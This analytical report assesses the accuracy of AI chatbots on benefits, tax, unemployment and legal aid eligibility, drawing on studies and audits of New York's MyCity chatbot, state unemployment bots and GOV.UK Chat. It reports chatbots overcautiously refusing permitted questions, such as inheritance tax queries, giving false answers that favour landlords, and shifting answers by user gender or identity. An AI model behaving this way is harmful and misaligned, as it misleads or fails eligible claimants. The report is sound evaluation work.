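| Ask | "Is anyone in your household disabled, or aged 60 or over?" | The person gives up before getting an answer |
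| Answer conditionally | "Your savings are too high unless someone in your household is disabled or aged 60 or over. The limit is then $4,750." | The person overlooks the part that applies to them |
| Decline | "I can't say whether you qualify. Contact your local SNAP office." | The person never contacts the office |

A conditional answer works well here because only one fact is missing and it has two possible values. Many programmes depend on more facts. In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) studied 82 New York City programmes and found that they depended on an average of 4.7 facts about the household, with one depending on 18. Five yes-or-no facts can combine in 32 ways. If the person has to meet all five conditions, the chatbot can list them. But if one fact changes what another condition requires, as disability changes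 the savings limit, asking is usually easier.

An assumption is less risky if the chatbot states it, because the person can then correct it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search many sources and write a long answer, on questions with important details missing. The agents most often answered without acknowledging the gap. When they did acknowledge it, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

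In three of the four conditions tested, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that ignored the missing detail. The agents may have noticed gaps mainly in questions where the missing detail mattered most, so this doesn't necessarily mean that stating an assumption makes an answer worse.

### Why models don't ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly gave a direct answer when asked the question itself. Models given retrieved text were even less likely to ask for clarification. If the same is true of missing facts, a chatbot that finds the right SNAP page may be more likely to quote the $3,000 limit without asking who lives in the home.

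Telling a model to ask questions does not reliably get users to supply a deciding fact they left out. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such an instruction either asked for clarification every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. "Can you tell me more about your situation?" would probably not prompt someone to mention a disabled child, because they don't know that it matters.

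Toles and colleagues gave each model they tested the rules for several New York benefits programmes and had another model play a household of up to six people. The tested model asked one question at a time until it indicated it had enough information, then predicted which programmes the household qualified for. On a set of cases chosen to cover many routes to a decision, GPT-4o was right 56.7% of the time when it reasoned in writing before each step, compared with 52.1% for always answering "not eligible". One of the researchers did the same task on 39 of those cases and was right 89.7% of the time.

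The models often stopped asking questions too early. They asked about the user but not the rest of the family, and they rarely asked how many people lived in the home. Some asked for a child's age without checking that there was a child. The study tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models, which are now old. Newer models may do much better, but testers could still check for these mistakes.

Toles and colleagues had GPT-4o convert each programme's rules into a short computer program before the conversation. When a required fact was missing, GPT-4o generated a question to get it, and the program computed the final decision. Accuracy rose to 63.3% on the first set of cases, but the system missed 61% of those in which the household qualified, compared with 54% for GPT-4o without the program. Accuracy also rose on a second set, based on population statistics, where the share missed fell from 75% to 33%.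 The system could not continue if someone answered "I don't know".

*PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes a tool for support workers at behavioural health organisations that splits the work in a similar way. GPT-4 extracts facts such as age, monthly income and savings, and fixed formulas check them against the eligibility rules. The tool also suggests follow-up questions, but the support worker asks them and can rephrase a question or help the client find a missing document.

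### How much conversation helped in the SNAP test

In its SNAP test, Vals AI measured how models performed with and without a conversation, and with and without web search. The table gives average criterion pass rates for the same 12 models in both versions of the test. It omits Claude Fable 5 because that model was only in the first version's comparison.

| Set-up | First version | Version 1.1 |
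|---|---|---|
| One reply, no search | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| One reply with search | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Conversation, no search | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Conversation with search | 55.0% | 58.4% |

Without search, conversation added 24.5 points in version 1.1 but only 7.6 points in Vals AI's first version (before rounding). About three-quarters of this difference comes from single-reply scores, which fell by 12.9 points between versions, while conversation scores rose by only 3.9 points. Vals AI doesn't explain the fall, so it is hard to say which version gives the better estimate of what conversation adds.

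Part of the gain probably comes from the test's design. The simulated claimant holds back some details at first, such as the size of the work bonus in the Indiana question. If a checklist item depends on that size, a model that gets only one reply has to cover every possibility to pass, while a model in a conversation can pass by addressing the actual amount.

Some of this advantage is realistic, because real people also leave things out. But a conversation gives the model more space to mention items on the checklist, and the simulated claimant can prompt it to do so. In the Missouri conversation, for example, the model asked no questions, but the claimant asked how the notice would arrive.

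Vals AI concludes that models become more accurate as they ask more and better questions, as caseworkers do. That may be true, but its published results include counts of web searches but not of questions. In version 1.1, every model gained between 18.5 and 27.4 points from conversation without search. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored lowest on single replies, gained 25.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained 24.3. If the gain came mainly from skill at asking questions, it would probably vary more between models.

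Vals AI could test this by putting all the claimant's details in the opening message and allowing one reply. If scores rose almost to the level seen in full conversations, missing facts would explain most of the gain from conversation. If scores stayed low, the extra replies and the claimant's prompts would be the likelier cause.

A stricter simulated claimant would also help. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user reveals a hidden fact only when the model asks a question that matches it. The test records whether the model asks before answering, how many hidden facts it recovers per turn and how well its final answer covers the expected information. Models of every size tended to answer without asking. Applying this design to SNAP would show whether a chatbot can find out about a disabled child the claimant hasn't mentioned.

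### When declining helps

Models seldom decline to answer. In the UK government guidance test by Majithia and colleagues, no model declined more than 1.4% of questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on questions that included some they should have declined. Models were generally right when they declined, but they often answered questions they should have declined. Larger or more accurate models were not consistently better at this, so a model that is more accurate on benefits rules may be no better at declining to answer when it lacks a fact.

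Whether declining helps depends on what the person does next. Suppose 100 people who qualify for a benefit ask a chatbot about it. If it declines and refers them to the agency, 50 apply. If it says they qualify, 80% of those who hear this apply, and if it says they don't, nobody applies. A chatbot that gives the right answer 90% of the time then leads to 72 applications, 22 more than declining would. One that is right 60% of the time leads to 48, slightly fewer than declining. The two options are equal when:

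accuracy = share who apply after a referral ÷ share who apply after hearing "yes"

In this example, that is 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. If a better referral led 70 people to apply, the chatbot would need to be right 87.5% of the time to do as well. These figures are invented, and they leave out people who don't qualify but may waste time applying if the chatbot wrongly tells them they do. But they show why the same chatbot might do better to answer where the agency is hard to reach and to decline where an adviser can take the call immediately.

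Vals AI reports that call waits at state SNAP offices routinely exceed an hour, and applicants told Jo and colleagues that they waited days or weeks for email replies. Only being referred to the agency may not help someone who cannot spend an hour on the phone during work.

A chatbot could also decline too readily. Propel notes that a very literal model might refuse every eligibility question because federal rules allow only state agency staff to decide who gets SNAP. That would be technically correct but useless to someone who wants to know whether applying is worthwhile. The chatbot can instead tell them that they appear to qualify and that the agency will decide.

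A chatbot usually does better to decline only the part of a question it cannot answer. For the person with $4,000, it could explain both savings limits, say that it cannot yet tell which applies, and link to the application. The person would then know which fact to check, and could reply with it to get a definite answer on savings.

### Facts that should not matter

Details irrelevant to eligibility may also influence a chatbot's answer. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether cues to a person's identity changed models' answers about 50 US benefits. They asked two yes-or-no questions about each benefit, one about someone who qualified and one about someone who didn't. ChatGPT drafted the cases, and the researchers checked them.

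Before each question, the researchers inserted one of 8,011 real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people whose gender, ethnicity and age were on record. They kept the wording of the benefits question the same, so a consistent difference between groups would suggest that the earlier conversation had affected the answer. They measured how likely each model was to answer "yes" or "no", and adjusted the gender comparison for age, ethnicity and type of conversation.

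In tests, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, which anyone can download, were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible than to tell men. Gender did not affect eligibility in any of the cases. Qwen3's answers varied with identity on more of the benefits questions than Llama 3's did.

The average difference was small. Kearney and colleagues show it only in a chart, where the scale for benefits runs from about −0.05 to 0 in log odds (the logarithm of the odds of a "yes"). A change of −0.05 would reduce a 50% chance of "yes" to 48.8%, so about 12 fewer people in every 1,000 would be told they qualify. A 90% chance would fall to about 89.5%. The study could detect such small differences because it had roughly 800,000 answers per model.

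An average can hide larger differences on individual questions. Across the study's five subjects, which also included medical and legal questions, answers to non-binary people differed significantly from answers to men on around 10–20% of questions. Chance alone would produce significant differences on about 5% at the significance level used.

Kearney and colleagues measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct, so these results don't show that women received more false negatives. Because half of the benefits questions described someone who was ineligible, a lower chance of "yes" could mean more eligible women were wrongly told "no", fewer ineligible women were wrongly told "yes", or both. Separate results for eligible and ineligible people would show which.

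Some of the questions seem to leave out information needed to answer them. One, about a financial assistance programme, describes a member of an American Indian tribe "with limited income and resources" but gives no amounts. A model has to guess whether the income is low enough, and the earlier conversation may influence its guess. If so, asking the user for the amount could reduce the effect of identity as well as make the answer more accurate. Kearney and colleagues could check this by comparing questions that give exact figures with those that don't.

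The set-up also differs from ordinary use. The earlier conversations were not about benefits, and for some of them the researchers had asked people to discuss their values or a controversial subject. Some people may have stated their gender, so the effect may not come from writing style alone. The models could answer only "yes" or "no", so they could not ask a question or give a conditional answer.

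Other research suggests that a user's identity can affect refusals too. MIT News reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 sometimes gave less accurate answers to some groups of users. According to Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking*, the models also refused more often when the user appeared less educated, less fluent in English or from particular countries. The test used questions about science and general facts, and all three models are now old. The findings are still a reason to measure abstentions separately for different groups, because the overall rate could be low even if people with limited English are often refused.

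### Does "check with your local office" help?

A chatbot can answer and then advise the person to confirm with the agency, but if nearly every answer includes this caveat, the reader can't use it to tell which answers are doubtful. There seem to be no counts of how often benefits answers include it, but similar advice is very common in answers to health questions. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 41 models gave 35,055 answers about mental health and recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and 66% of answers to clinicians.

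People may also learn to ignore repeated warnings that turn out to be unfounded, which *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes as alarm fatigue. The paper suggests showing a warning only when errors are especially likely. For benefits, that could mean when the answer rests on an assumption about the household or on a rule that has just changed.

Direct evidence on whether people heed disclaimers is weak. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice with a disclaimer in one of three formats or with none. The format did not significantly affect how much people said the disclaimer influenced them, and trust in the advice averaged 3.94 out of 5. But people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one, so the question was a poor measure of influence. Most participants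 had a master's degree, so they may not be typical of people seeking benefits.

The interviews by Jo and colleagues are more relevant. Their SNAP chatbot included disclaimers, and the researchers also warned participants that it could be wrong. Five of the ten applicants still accepted its answers without wanting to check them. Others said they would look for the official website or call the SNAP office. This suggests that warnings don't persuade everyone to check, but the sample is very small, and people may not do what they say in an interview.

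JUSTICE found that few people in legal disputes relied on a chatbot alone. This is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that caveats led them to seek other help, because many would have done so anyway. No published study seems to have measured how many people contact a benefits office because a chatbot told them to.

Advice to check with the local office is probably least effective when a model wrongly tells someone they don't qualify. People told they qualify will usually deal with the agency anyway when they apply, but those told they don't have little reason to wait on hold for an answer they expect to be the same.

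A more specific caveat would give users who qualify a reason to apply. The chatbot could write, "This assumes that nobody in your household is disabled or aged 60 or over. If someone is, your savings are under the limit and you should apply." Users can check that without calling anyone. Researchers could compare this wording with the standard caveat by giving each to a random half of users who qualify and counting how many in each group apply.

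## Official chatbots that answer from government text

Many of the errors described so far come from old or irrelevant text in a chatbot's training data or search results. An agency can try to avoid these errors by offering a chatbot that answers only from the agency's current guidance. Such a chatbot should give outdated rules, or rules from other areas, less often. Users can follow a link to the page behind each answer, and staff can fix some mistakes by correcting that page.

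The UK government press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* promised "clear, reliable answers" from the government's own chatbot. Answers drawn from government text are reliable only if the system finds every relevant passage and the model keeps every condition in those passages. Official chatbots have given wrong answers even when the correct rule was on a government website.

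### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its online services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, and the city said it would provide "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Five months later, the non-profit news site The Markup tested it for *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) and found that business owners who followed some of its answers would break the law.

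The reporters asked whether buildings have to accept Section 8 vouchers, which are federal subsidies that pay part of the rent for people on low incomes, and whether a landlord has to take tenants on rental assistance. The chatbot answered no. But landlords in New York City may not turn tenants away because of the source of their income, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives.

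These were landlords' questions, but wrong answers would harm tenants. Someone who meets every eligibility rule for a voucher can still be unable to use it if landlords believe they are allowed to refuse it.

The table lists the main errors that The Markup reported. Rosalind Black, a housing director at the legal assistance charity Legal Services NYC, found the ones about lockouts and rent levels when she tried the chatbot.

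| Subject | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers | Landlords do not have to accept them | Landlords may not refuse them, with a minor exception |
| Lockouts | A landlord may lock out a tenant | Illegal once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Rent levels | There are no restrictions | Limits apply to many rent-stabilised homes |
| Cash | A restaurant may refuse it | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it |
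| Tips | An employer may take them | Illegal, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Staff schedules | No rules on telling staff about changes | The city has such rules |
| Funeral prices | A business may conceal them | The Federal Trade Commission bans this |

While other errors favoured landlords and employers, the chatbot also wrongly told landlords that they could not evict tenants for refusing to pay rent, according to a news report cited in *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025).

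The chatbot once gave a reporter the right answer about vouchers. When ten members of The Markup's staff separately asked the same question, all ten got a wrong answer. If the chatbot had been right 26% of the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been only about 5%, so it was probably wrong in most cases. But a tester who asked only once could have got the right answer and concluded that the chatbot was reliable on this question.

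The city's website already explained that discrimination by source of income is illegal, according to Quartz. The city published little about the chatbot's design, so it is unclear whether that page was among the 2,000 the chatbot used. If the page was missing, the chatbot should have declined to answer. It may instead have answered from training data about places that have no such rule.

The Markup's tests do not give an error rate, because reporters were looking for mistakes on important subjects. A city spokesperson said the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, but did not say how many it had misinformed. The Markup could not tell whether anyone had acted on the false information.

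### What New York changed

Within days of the investigation, the city described the chatbot more prominently as "a beta product" and warned users on its web page not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). Despite the warning, the chatbot answered yes when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

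Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. Officials later improved some answers and appeared to restrict which questions it would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed closing it to save money, putting its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its main website.

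### Unemployment chatbots in 25 US states

New York's chatbot was for businesses, but many US states have chatbots for people claiming unemployment insurance, which pays workers who lose a job through no fault of their own. Ho and colleagues searched state websites and found 25 of these chatbots. They asked each three questions and counted an answer as helpful if it dealt with the question directly or linked to a page that did.

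Most of these chatbots offered preset topics and tried to match typed questions to answers that staff had written in advance. Ho and colleagues identified five that appeared to use generative AI instead, in Florida, Indiana, Michigan, Mississippi and South Dakota. The table separates the two groups, using the results for each state in the article's appendix.

| Question | Helpful, all 25 | Helpful, 5 generative | Helpful, other 20 |
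|---|---|---|---|
| How do I file for unemployment insurance? | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| What documents do I need to file? | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Am I eligible if I quit because of health issues? | 6 | 5 | 1 |

All five generative chatbots gave a helpful answer to every question. The other 20 gave 13 helpful answers out of 60, and only one of them answered the health question helpfully. Much of the poor overall result therefore comes from the older technology these 20 use. Texas's chatbot connected the user to a live agent at the first question, which Ho and colleagues did not count as a helpful answer. This is slightly unfair to Texas, because a claimant might prefer a live agent to a link.

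Officials had praised some of the chatbots that performed poorly. Georgia claimed that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99% of the time, but the chatbot could not answer the question about documents. New York State's chatbot won an innovation award but answered none of the three questions.

Answers written by staff in advance can also mislead people when the software picks the wrong one. New Jersey's chatbot answered a question about documents with a notice that federal pandemic benefits had ended. The notice was true, but a claimant could take it to mean that unemployment insurance was no longer available.

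Colorado's chatbot answered the health question with the general rule that people who leave work voluntarily are usually disqualified unless they had a good reason attributable to the employer. It also warned that quitting just to get benefits is fraud. Many state laws allow claims from people who leave for health reasons, so this kind of answer could discourage someone who qualifies from applying.

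### Harder questions for the generative chatbots

Ho and colleagues then asked the five generative chatbots 11 harder questions and checked the answers against official sources such as the states' claimant handbooks.

| State | Correct | Wrong | Could not verify | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mississippi | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Florida | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
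| South Dakota | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 39 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Of the 55 answers, 39 (71%) were correct. Ordinary users would probably see a higher rate, because the researchers partly based the questions on types known to cause errors in language models. One question began by claiming that people who quit because they are dissatisfied can still get benefits. None of the chatbots agreed, although Florida's just thanked the user and asked what else it could help with.

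South Dakota's chatbot left the most questions unanswered, and only three of the six answers it did give were correct, compared with seven of eight for Michigan's.

All five wrong answers involved a number or a date. Mississippi requires a claimant to have earned at least $780 in their highest-earning quarter of the base period, the 12 months of past earnings that the state examines. The chatbot applied the $780 minimum to the whole base period, so someone who earned $200 in each quarter, or $800 in all, would meet the minimum as the chatbot described it but not the state's actual requirement.

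In Florida, total earnings in the base period must be at least 1.5 times those in the highest quarter. The chatbot stated this formula correctly. Ho and colleagues then asked it about a claimant who earned $7,000 in total and $3,000 in the highest quarter, so the requirement was $4,500. The chatbot concluded that $7,000 was not enough, a false negative that could have stopped someone from applying.

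Michigan's chatbot also stated a rule correctly and then misapplied it. The base period is the first four of the last five completed quarters, so for a claim filed between January and March 2020, it runs from October 2018 to September 2019. The chatbot listed the right five quarters but chose the last four, which would have counted wages from late 2019 and ignored wages from late 2018.

Finding better text would not have prevented the Florida and Michigan errors. A more direct fix is to have the model extract the figures and an ordinary program do the calculation, as Toles and colleagues did for New York City's benefits.

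The audit is a limited test of restricting a model to official text. Ho and colleagues inferred from the five chatbots' disclaimers and behaviour that they were generative, and it is unclear whether they answer only from state guidance. South Dakota's chatbot carries a warning that its training information may be out of date. The audit also gives one result per question, so it does not show whether a chatbot would give the same answer if asked again.

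When Ho and colleagues ran an earlier version of the audit in August 2024, Indiana's was the only generative chatbot they found, and it misstated the state's earnings requirement. But in July 2025 the chatbot answered that question correctly.

### GOV.UK Chat's own results

GOV.UK Chat is a clearer test because the Government Digital Service restricts it to guidance on GOV.UK and has published accuracy figures. In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions through the GOV.UK app over four weeks.

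The accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers and count one as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. This is stricter than a criterion pass rate. An answer that covers only part of the question can fail, so the 10% counted as inaccurate includes incomplete answers as well as false ones.

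The system does not answer every question. The Government Digital Service reports that it now answers 88% of questions that are in scope, meaning that government guidance covers them. If the 90% applies to those answers, the share of in-scope questions that get an accurate answer is:

0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792, or about 79%

Of every 1,000 in-scope questions, an estimated 792 or so would get an accurate answer, 88 an inaccurate one and 120 no answer. This estimate combines an 88% answer rate with 90% accuracy on answered questions, and the two figures may come from different sets of questions. If accuracy on the answered questions were 85%, the share of in-scope questions answered accurately would fall from 79% to 75%. The share would be lower across all questions, because some are out of scope.

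People in the second pilot asked about four questions each on average. If each in-scope question has an 8.8% chance of an inaccurate answer and errors are independent, someone who asks four such questions has about a 31% chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer (1 − 0.912^4 ≈ 0.31). The real figure is probably lower, because errors are likely to cluster on difficult subjects.

In the seven weeks after a quiet release on 26 March 2026, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and the Government Digital Service reported that performance matched the recent pilot. At that level, about 1,300 answers would have been inaccurate if all the questions were in scope. Benefits, tax and transport were the three subjects in greatest demand, but the Government Digital Service has not published a separate accuracy score for benefits. Questions about eligibility may well be harder than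 average, because their answers depend on more conditions than the price of a passport does.

Users' opinions add little to the evidence on accuracy. In the follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages probably come from only 45 people, since the app study analysed 45 survey responses and the figures match 33 and 29 out of 45. Users could also easily rate a confident but incomplete answer as useful.

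The rise from 76% to 90% also doesn't show how much official text helps, because the Government Digital Service attributes it to its data scientists and to better underlying models. If the earliest version was already restricted to GOV.UK guidance, nearly a quarter of its answers still failed.

*AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat became available to all users of the app, which had 563,000 registered users in May 2026. In August, the Government Digital Service still called the chatbot an experimental tool in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

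### What outside testers found

Several outsiders tested GOV.UK Chat around its official launch in May 2026. Most of their questions were about tax, but they involved the kinds of thresholds and conditions that also decide benefits claims.

The tax group LITRG asked the chatbot whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay the winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating costs. It answered no. But the government recovers the payment from people whose total taxable income is over £35,000, so this person would have to repay it if they had more than £2,000 of other taxable income.

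The question left out total income, which the answer depended on, and the chatbot gave its conclusion before mentioning it. The reply then suggested checking total income and linked to the right guidance, but LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) warns that some users would read only the first line.

LITRG also asked the chatbot whether someone who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, which applies to profits on many assets. The chatbot said no tax would be due. It did not mention that the tax system generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so there may be tax to pay. This error was more serious than the one about heating because nothing later in the answer corrected it.

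The chatbot answered other questions well. When LITRG asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return, it gave the correct £10,000 threshold for savings income and explained that other circumstances could still require a return. LITRG's overall impression was that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but it published no score and noted that its sample was much smaller than the government's.

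### The childcare answer at exactly £100,000

The most widely reported error was about Tax-Free Childcare, a government scheme that helps working parents with childcare costs. Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked the chatbot whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his eligibility. It replied that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit", according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. The scheme has an upper income limit of £100,000.

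The reason was therefore false, but the conclusion may have been right. A £1,000 rise takes pay to exactly £100,000. If the scheme excludes only people with income above £100,000, as is likely, someone with no other relevant income would still qualify. If it also excludes people at exactly £100,000, the conclusion was wrong too.

A test that checked only whether the yes or no was correct could have passed this answer. But a parent who believed the reason in it could lose out later, for example by accepting another £1,000 pay rise without realising it would end their eligibility.

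The consumer group Which? found a similar problem with income tax. It reports that the chatbot says no if someone asks whether they start paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year. This is correct, because tax applies only to earnings above that amount, but it could mislead someone who wants to know roughly when deductions begin.

Testers can avoid this problem by asking about both sides of a threshold. For childcare, they could ask about a rise from £99,000 to £100,000, then about one from £99,000 to £101,000. A chatbot that misses the income limit would probably answer yes to both and get the second wrong. Propel's paired questions about savings in Texas and California work in a similar way.

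Which? also asked about tax on rental income. The answer correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It did not explain that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses, so a landlord with £3,000 in expenses could believe they can use both.

### How true text produces a wrong answer

Most of these errors could have occurred even if the chatbot took its answer from accurate guidance, because an answer that leaves out a condition can mislead. No tester has published the passages that GOV.UK Chat retrieved for the disputed answers, so the exact cause of each error is unknown. But the Government Digital Service's description of the system shows where conditions can get lost.

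Before anyone asks a question, software selects suitable GOV.UK pages and splits them into sections. It keeps the page's headings with each section so that a figure stays attached to the right subject. Splitting still causes difficulty when a rule and its exception are in different sections, as can happen with the Universal Credit savings limit.

The search looks for sections similar in meaning to the user's question and ranks current and relevant pages higher. A question about a pay rise may resemble a passage about reporting changes at work more than one about an income limit. If the search misses the passage about the limit, the model answers without it. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that the search still has trouble with some unusual wording.

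The model then writes an answer from the sections it receives. It can omit a condition even if the search worked perfectly. The heating reply included the instruction to check total income, so the model probably had the full rule but still opened with "No". The Government Digital Service instructs the model to use only GOV.UK guidance, but that doesn't ensure that the answer includes every condition in the guidance.

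The more conditions a rule has, the more likely a chatbot's answer is to leave one out. As an invented example, suppose each condition has a 98% chance of reaching the answer, independently of the others. An answer would then include all the conditions about 90% of the time for a rule with five (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90) and about 82% of the time for a rule with ten. A chatbot could therefore do well on simple questions and much worse on benefits with many conditions.

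### Claims that no rule exists

Several of the worst errors were false statements that a rule or limit did not exist. New York's chatbot answered that there were "no regulations in New York City that require businesses to accept cash" and no restrictions on rent. GOV.UK Chat answered that Tax-Free Childcare had no upper income limit.

A system that retrieves only a few passages is poorly suited to establishing that a rule doesn't exist. One passage is enough to show that a rule exists, but showing that none exists takes either a page that says so or a search of everything relevant. If the retrieved passages don't mention an income limit, the answer should state only that the system hasn't found one. A false claim that there is no limit usually produces a false positive on eligibility, while a false claim that there are no exceptions produces a false negative.

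A check that compares the answer with the retrieved text can catch this if it treats claims the text doesn't address as unsupported. It cannot catch a condition that the search missed and the answer leaves out. The Government Digital Service measures groundedness (whether an answer strictly follows the retrieved content) separately from factual accuracy and factual completeness, so an answer could score perfectly for groundedness and still fail on completeness.

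More thorough searching could help, but it takes time. GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and users were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster replies. The best model in Vals AI's SNAP test took about 30 minutes per question. An official chatbot could search longer only for some questions, for example by running a second search for limits and exceptions before telling someone whether they qualify.

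### When the chatbot should ask or decline

GOV.UK Chat can now ask a clarifying question when the user's wording is ambiguous. The Government Digital Service added this after the web pilot, in which some people got no answer because of how they phrased their question. But the heating question was clearly worded and only left out the user's other income, so a feature that looks for unclear wording might not ask about it.

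The system is also designed to give a partial answer when GOV.UK does not contain a complete one. This is reasonable if the answer states what is missing, for example "This page does not cover your council's scheme", so that the reader knows to look elsewhere. Without such a warning, someone given half the conditions may think they have them all. The published results do not show how assessors score partial answers that include such a warning.

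Refusing to answer can also be a problem. When Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, the chatbot repeatedly refused, sometimes because it could not give advice. Rewording the question did not help. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat does not attempt to provide advice, and the system separates requests for advice from questions it can answer with guidance.

This sorting can seem arbitrary. The chatbot refused a general question about inheritance tax, but gave LITRG's imagined pensioner a direct "No" about their own payment. Neidle argued that the chatbot "gives the impression it provides advice", whatever the government calls it. An answer about someone's own case works as advice when they are deciding whether to claim.

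US agencies face a similar problem because the Department of Labor allows only civil servants hired on merit to advise individual claimants on their eligibility. Ho and colleagues report that Indiana's chatbot took a user's earnings and told the user that they met two of the requirements, which may have broken this rule. A chatbot could reduce this risk by listing the requirements and letting users compare them with their earnings, but many people find that comparison the hardest part.

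An official name may also make people less likely to check a chatbot's answers. The legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky argue that automated guidance encourages reliance because it seems personal and makes complex law look simple. This is plausible, but Ho and colleagues, who discuss the argument, note that it is largely theoretical. Reliance matters because the user usually suffers the consequences of a wrong official answer.

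### Other languages

Studies of official chatbots also provide little evidence on accuracy in languages other than English. The Markup found that New York's chatbot made similar errors in other languages. Florida's unemployment chatbot works in three languages and California's in seven, but Ho and colleagues did not publish accuracy results by language. GOV.UK Chat has no translation feature because, according to Which?, the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate.

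This caution avoids one source of error, but people who don't read English well may turn to a general-purpose chatbot instead, where nobody checks the translation either. The government could test whether translation makes answers worse by having bilingual benefits advisers mark the same answers in both languages, looking especially for missing conditions.

### Measuring what official text adds

None of these cases isolates the effect of restricting a model to official text, because the chatbots used different models, answered different questions and were marked to different standards. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but its summary of the pilots gives no figures for that comparison. The minister for digital government, Ian Murray, made a separate comparison, calling GOV.UK Chat "much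 more accurate than the human context".

A direct test would compare one model's answers to the same benefits questions when it relies on training alone, searches the open web, or uses only GOV.UK guidance. Experts would mark the answers without knowing which set-up produced them. They would record false negatives, false positives, missing conditions and abstentions separately, because restricting the model to official guidance might reduce outdated answers but increase incomplete ones.

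The test should include questions that GOV.UK guidance cannot fully answer, such as those about council hardship funds. An open search might find the council's page, while the restricted system should say that it cannot answer fully. Asking each question several times would show whether the answers change. New York's voucher question suggests that a single attempt can miss this.

Agencies can also write guidance so that chatbots are less likely to miss eligibility conditions. If a page states the entitlement and its limit in one sentence, such as "You can get this only if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less", splitting the page into sections is less likely to separate them. The Government Digital Service cannot easily add a special fix for each wrong answer, because GOV.UK Chat covers hundreds of thousands of pages and any change to the system has to work across all of them. Rewriting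 a sentence on one page avoids that problem and also helps people who read the page themselves.

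## Who qualifies for legal aid, and whether a model can tell

Legal aid is free or subsidised legal help. Someone who has lost a benefit or fallen behind with the rent may need it to appeal or to keep their home. To qualify, they must pass a financial test and have a problem that the scheme or office covers. A chatbot can look up the financial limits, but many US offices keep their rules on which problems they cover in internal guides for staff.

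### The financial test in the United States

The Legal Services Corporation (LSC) distributes federal money to local legal aid programmes and caps their clients' income at 125% of the federal poverty guidelines. LSC's *Income Level for Individuals Eligible for Assistance* (2026) gives the current limit as $19,950 a year for one person and $41,250 for a household of four in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC. The one-person limit is $24,938 in Alaska and $22,950 in Hawaii.

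The income limits change every January. The previous year's limit for one person was $19,563 (Legal Services Corporation, 2025), so a chatbot still using it would wrongly tell someone with an income of $19,800 that they earn too much.

Some people with incomes above the current figure can still qualify. An office can adopt exceptions for people with incomes between 125% and 200% of the guidelines, up to $31,920 for one person. The limit can also depend on the type of case. *Financial Eligibility Guidelines for Title XX and LSC-Funded Legal Services* (2026), from the US legal aid provider NLSA, sets a one-person limit of $29,925 for mortgage foreclosures and $37,506 for some referrals to volunteer lawyers. A single homeowner with an income of $25,000 is over NLSA's general limit but under its foreclosure limit. In Texas, *Financial Eligibility Guidelines* (2026), from the legal aid funder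 TEAJF, lists ceilings of 125%, 187.5% and 200%, so the limit may also depend on which fund pays for the case. A chatbot that gives $19,950 as the only limit will wrongly tell some eligible people that they don't qualify.

### The financial test in England and Wales

Civil legal aid in England and Wales has one national means test with three limits. Legal Aid Agency's *Keycard 62* (2026) gives these figures from 6 April 2026:

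| What the test measures | Limit |
|---|---|
| Gross income | £2,657 a month, or more with over four dependent children |
| Disposable income | £733 a month |
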